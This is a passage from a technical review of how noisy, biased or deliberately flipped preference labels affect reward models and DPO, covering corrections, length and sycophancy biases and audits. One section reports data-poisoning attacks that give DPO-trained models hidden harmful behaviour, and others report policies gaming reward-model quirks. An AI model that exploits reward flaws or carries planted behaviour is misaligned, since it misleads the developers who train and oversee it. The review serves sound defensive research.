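*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded labels, which record how much better one response is than the other. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. Accuracy fell least on safety comparisons and more on difficult chat and reasoning comparisons. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so these shares overstate how many labels were wrong.

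At low label error rates, DPO's implicit reward loses about as much accuracy as a separate reward model does. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF with DPO and with Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels. The table shows the implicit reward's accuracy in per cent.

| Method and type of error | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
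| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| DPO, dependent on length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO, dependent on length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

With 10% random errors, DPO lost one point, about as much as the reward models lost in *Aligning to Illusions*. The two experiments used different networks, so they can't establish which method is more robust, but they give no sign of a large difference at that error rate.

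Two studies of the trained policies are less favourable to DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found plain DPO highly sensitive to the errors. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and SimPO deteriorated faster than the other methods tested. Both studies compared DPO with variants built to resist noise, so they don't show how RLHF would have performed with the same labels.

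### Corrections for random errors

If the developer knows the error rate, a small change to the loss removes its effect on average. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ be the ordinary loss for a pair and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. This holds for both reward models and DPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) develops a correction for DPO that assumes the error rate is known. In practice, the developer has to estimate the rate by trying several values on held-out data.

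Label smoothing, a simpler option, replaces the target of 1 for the chosen response with a slightly lower number such as 0.9, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

A developer can also look for the bad labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by preference strength, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. The weakest 20% of pairs significantly harmed the reward model, and reversing their labels improved it, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. Training on only the strongest pairs had a different drawback, as the loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns.

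Some avoidable error comes from how the developer reads the judge's answer. Melikidze and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to score responses from 1 to 5 and compared its scores with existing UltraFeedback-style preferences. When they used the whole number it wrote, 14.7% of pairs tied, and the preferred response scored higher 75.4% of the time. When they instead averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, there were no ties and the figure rose to 76.7%. Asking the model to reason first lowered it to 73.5%, because the model then usually put all its probability on a single score.

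### Preferences for length and formatting

In the Pythia experiment, DPO lost more accuracy when 10% of the labels had length-dependent errors than when 40% had random errors. Random errors partly cancel out across a dataset, whereas length-dependent errors all push the model towards the same wrong rule. Dr.DPO withstood length-dependent errors in 10% of the labels, but its accuracy fell below 50% at higher rates, so a correction for random noise can do worse than plain DPO when labels are biased.

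Both methods can learn a length preference from the judge, RLHF through the reward model's scores and DPO directly from the pairs. A length penalty can counter this in either method. A developer using RLHF can subtract $\alpha$ points per token from the reward. R-DPO, a variant with a length term in its loss, has the ideal policy that would result from subtracting such a penalty from ordinary DPO's implicit reward.

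Real training may not reach that ideal. The penalty is also easier to adjust in RLHF, because the developer can change it and rerun reinforcement learning without new labels or a new reward model. R-DPO also needs no new labels, but the developer has to retrain the policy to see the effect.

A judge that favours headings and bullet points causes the same problem with formatting. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, tried to correct the judge instead. They trained it with DPO on pairs of judgements in which the order, length or formatting of the answers had changed but their meaning had not. They also used GRPO to reward it for reaching the same verdict whether it scored answers separately or compared them. Together with initial supervised fine-tuning, this raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement was 75.7% without the DPO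 stage and 74.5% without the GRPO stage.

### Agreement with the user and the judge's own style

A sycophantic judge prefers answers that agree with the user. This bias can enter the labels indirectly, because agreement correlates with other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A judge that favours short answers could therefore reward agreement too.

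The two methods may spread such a bias differently. In Razin and colleagues' experiments on generalisation, explicit reward models extended a preference to paraphrases, while DPO's implicit reward depended more on particular words. If this also holds for sycophancy, a reward model would be more likely to reward agreement however it was worded, while DPO would mainly favour the phrases in the chosen responses. Those experiments didn't use sycophantic labels, so this is only a prediction.

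The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for a judge's preference for its own style, because style consists largely of wording, which DPO can learn directly. Under either method, the same judge would score the copied style as an improvement, so the developer needs a judge from another model family to detect it. *FairJudge* lists the identity of the model that wrote an answer among the irrelevant cues that can sway language-model judges.

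### Cyclic preferences

Cyclic preferences lead to equal scores only if the dataset contains each comparison equally often. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the dataset has 200 comparisons of A with B, 200 of B with C and 100 of C with A. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 0.53 points above B and B about 0.53 points above C, so A is about 1.06 points above C even though C won all 100 comparisons between them.

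A reward model and a DPO policy that are both sufficiently flexible fit the same scores, so they make the same error. With beta at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of A's probability to C's by about 39,000. The winner depends only on which comparisons the developer collected most often, so reversing the proportions would change the winner even if the judge stayed the same.

Having the judge score all the responses avoids preference cycles, but it may change the labels, since a judge's scores can contradict its pairwise choices.

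### Deliberately corrupted labels

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, and so may need to reverse far fewer. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that corrupting about 0.5% of the data could give a DPO-trained model a hidden harmful behaviour. An earlier study of PPO put the figure at 3% to 4%.

The 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker picks the most influential pairs, which weakens it as evidence against DPO. With randomly picked pairs, DPO needed 4% to 5%, close to the figure for PPO. There may still be a real difference, because the earlier study found that picking pairs with large reward gaps made attacks on PPO no more efficient. However, the two studies did not compare the methods under the same conditions. Reward models can also be vulnerable to very small attacks. *SAFER* (2025) cites work that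 manipulated them by reversing only 0.3% of the labels.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that, under linear modelling assumptions, RLHF and DPO both reduce to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression from corrupted labels. It also shows that when annotators randomise some of their labels for privacy, corruption is harder to handle if it happens after this step than before it. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attacks on both methods in which the attacker adds preference pairs to bring the policy close to a chosen target.

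*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the fact that, in a simplified policy with fixed features, reversing a label shifts the pair's DPO gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. If the implicit reward gap is $d$, the gradient has weight $\sigma(-d)$ under a correct label and weight $\sigma(d)$ in the opposite direction under a reversed one, and the shift is constant because these weights sum to one. The paper's methods remove or down-weight suspicious pairs. The paper also bounds the error that remains when an attacker reverses at most $K$ labels, including the harm from discarding good pairs.

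### When correcting one bias creates another

Developers often correct a known bias one feature at a time. Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a developer penalises length during GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with an existing reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

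They ran each setting with four random seeds. TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave that its TriviaQA answers were right.

| Training | Response length | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 192 tokens | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| No penalty | 204 tokens | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
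| $\lambda = 4$ | 188 tokens | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| $\lambda = 8$ | 170 tokens | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Ordinary GRPO had caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who tested only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

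Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which training stops exploiting one feature and starts exploiting another. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, and that the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident wording that remained. This explanation is less certain than the harm. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from more wrong answers. They also didn't measure whether the reward model rewarded confidence, and they used only one policy and one reward model. The loss of accuracy also varied considerably, and at the highest penalty the 95% interval for accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52.

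They cite a similar case from PPO, in which Miao and colleagues (2025) re-examined a length penalty and found that the policy's win rate still declined late in training, this time accompanied by overly cautious refusals.

### Why a fixed set of responses cannot reveal the substitution

Researchers usually test a correction by applying the corrected reward model to a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known.

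The proof uses a response with three numerical features, which can stand for length, confident wording and quality. The reward model adds the three together, although only quality should count. The developer then removes length from the sum. In the fixed test set the three features are unrelated, so the correction appears to work perfectly.

The effect on the policy depends on how the features vary together in the reference model's responses. If the features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best policy for a reward with weights $c$ has average features $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length therefore changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$. The table gives four cases with $\beta$ and every variance set to 1.

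| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Useful information removed |

The four cases differ only in their reference model. They share a reward model, correction and test set, so their test results are identical. If longer responses are less confident because they hedge more, the correlation between length and confidence is negative, and removing the reward for length raises confidence, as in the GRPO experiment.

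The proof requires the test responses to come from a different distribution than the reference model's. If the responses come from the reference model and beta is known, the developer can reweight them to estimate how the trained policy will behave, though the estimate is poor when that policy favours responses the reference model rarely gives. The theorem doesn't establish how often corrections fail in practice.

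In principle, the developer can solve the problem by sampling from the policies trained before and after the correction, then comparing their true quality and every irrelevant feature of concern. This distinguishes the four outcomes, but a bias can still move to a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported all the necessary evidence.

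Their tests with best-of-n selection show that an average can mislead. One published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval after the correction. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original.

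### How the result applies to DPO

DPO's implicit reward exists only once the policy is trained, so a developer can't correct it before then. If the developer takes this reward after training, subtracts a length term and finds the best policy for the corrected reward, the situation is mathematically the same as with an ordinary reward model. The impossibility proof then applies to tests that ignore the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

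Most corrections for DPO instead change the loss, as R-DPO and SimPO do, or change the preference pairs, and the developer then trains a new policy. The proof doesn't formally cover these corrections, but Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limitation because a fixed test set still doesn't contain the new policy's responses. The positive result also applies to them, because comparing samples from the two policies doesn't require knowing how either was trained.

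### What a developer can audit before training the policy

In RLHF, the developer can audit the reward model between the two stages by rewriting a response to change one feature, such as its length or tone, and checking whether the score changes. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in their GRPO experiment. The auditors kept length constant and tested 17 features. The reward model favoured ten that a strong language-model judge counted against a response, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

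*SAFER* applies a sparse autoencoder to the reward model, a network that breaks internal activations down into features that are easier to interpret. A developer can use these features to find preference pairs that affect safety and to investigate bad labels before the policy learns from them.

Such audits help predict the policy's performance but can't replace testing it. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's RewardBench accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce substantially different policies.

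With DPO, the developer can audit the labels before training, for example by counting how often the longer response wins, but can audit the implicit reward only afterwards. This limitation matters less because a DPO run often takes little enough compute to repeat. The developer can also train a small reward model on the same labels as a diagnostic, which may reveal suspicious pairs but can't show which errors DPO itself will add.

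### A more accurate annotator that produced worse policies

To choose a judge for their preference pairs, Melikidze and colleagues compared several language models with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2. The reward model scored higher than the language models. But in early experiments, models fine-tuned with its scores as labels were significantly worse, so the researchers chose a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters instead. They give no figures or explanation for the worse results.

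The faults that the independent audit found in the same reward model are one possible explanation. A benchmark may contain few responses with the odd features that this reward model scores highly, whereas a pool of answers from 30 models may contain many, and choosing the highest-scoring answers would select for them. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data. Still, the result is a reason not to choose an annotator by benchmark accuracy alone. A short training run with each candidate's labels gives more direct evidence.

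### A calibrated judge's labels used directly in DPO

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (November 2026), Qian used a judge's labels to make a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters write less formulaically. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to identify the right answer in 16 test pairs, and got all 16. It then compared 382 pairs of short essays twice, with the order reversed the second time. Qian kept only the 307 pairs on which both verdicts agreed, set aside 67 of them for testing, and used the rest for DPO.

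The first run trained on 89 pairs in four and a half minutes. On new essays, the trained model won 18 comparisons with the original, lost two and tied four, a win rate of 83.3% with ties counted as half. These 24 comparisons came from only eight prompts, and the 95% interval runs from 70.8% to 93.8%. The same judge labelled the training pairs and decided the comparisons, so the result shows that DPO taught the model this judge's preferences, but not that people would agree with the judge.

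A second run on 240 pairs exposed a bias that the filter had missed. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, but the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75. In 68% of the order-consistent pairs, the judge had chosen the shorter essay. Checking both orders removes labels that depend on position, but it keeps labels that come from a consistent preference for shorter answers.

| Training | Pairs | Median length (characters) | Win rate against the original |
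|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 237 | – |
| DPO, first run | 89 | 151 | 83.3% |
| DPO, second run | 240 | 75 | Not tested |
| DPO on pairs of nearly equal length | 90 | 121 | Not tested |
| DPO with a supervised term, weight 0.3 | 240 | 173 | Not tested |
| DPO with a supervised term, weight 0.1 | 240 | 156 | 77.1% |

Limiting the pairs to length differences of 30 characters did not solve the problem, which Qian attributes to a link between conversational style and brevity. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen essays worked better. At a weight of 0.3, this loss also removed the improvement in style, but at 0.1 the improvement remained. The median lengths for the last three runs are higher in the paper's text than in its table, so the exact lengths are uncertain, but both show the collapse and the partial recovery.

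In a direct comparison on 24 pairs, the final model won 47.9% of the time against the model from the first run, which is not a detectable difference. Qian did not train a reward model on the labels, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF would have shortened the essays as much. RLHF would have given the developer a chance to notice the preference for brevity in the reward model's scores, but counting the labels was enough to find it.
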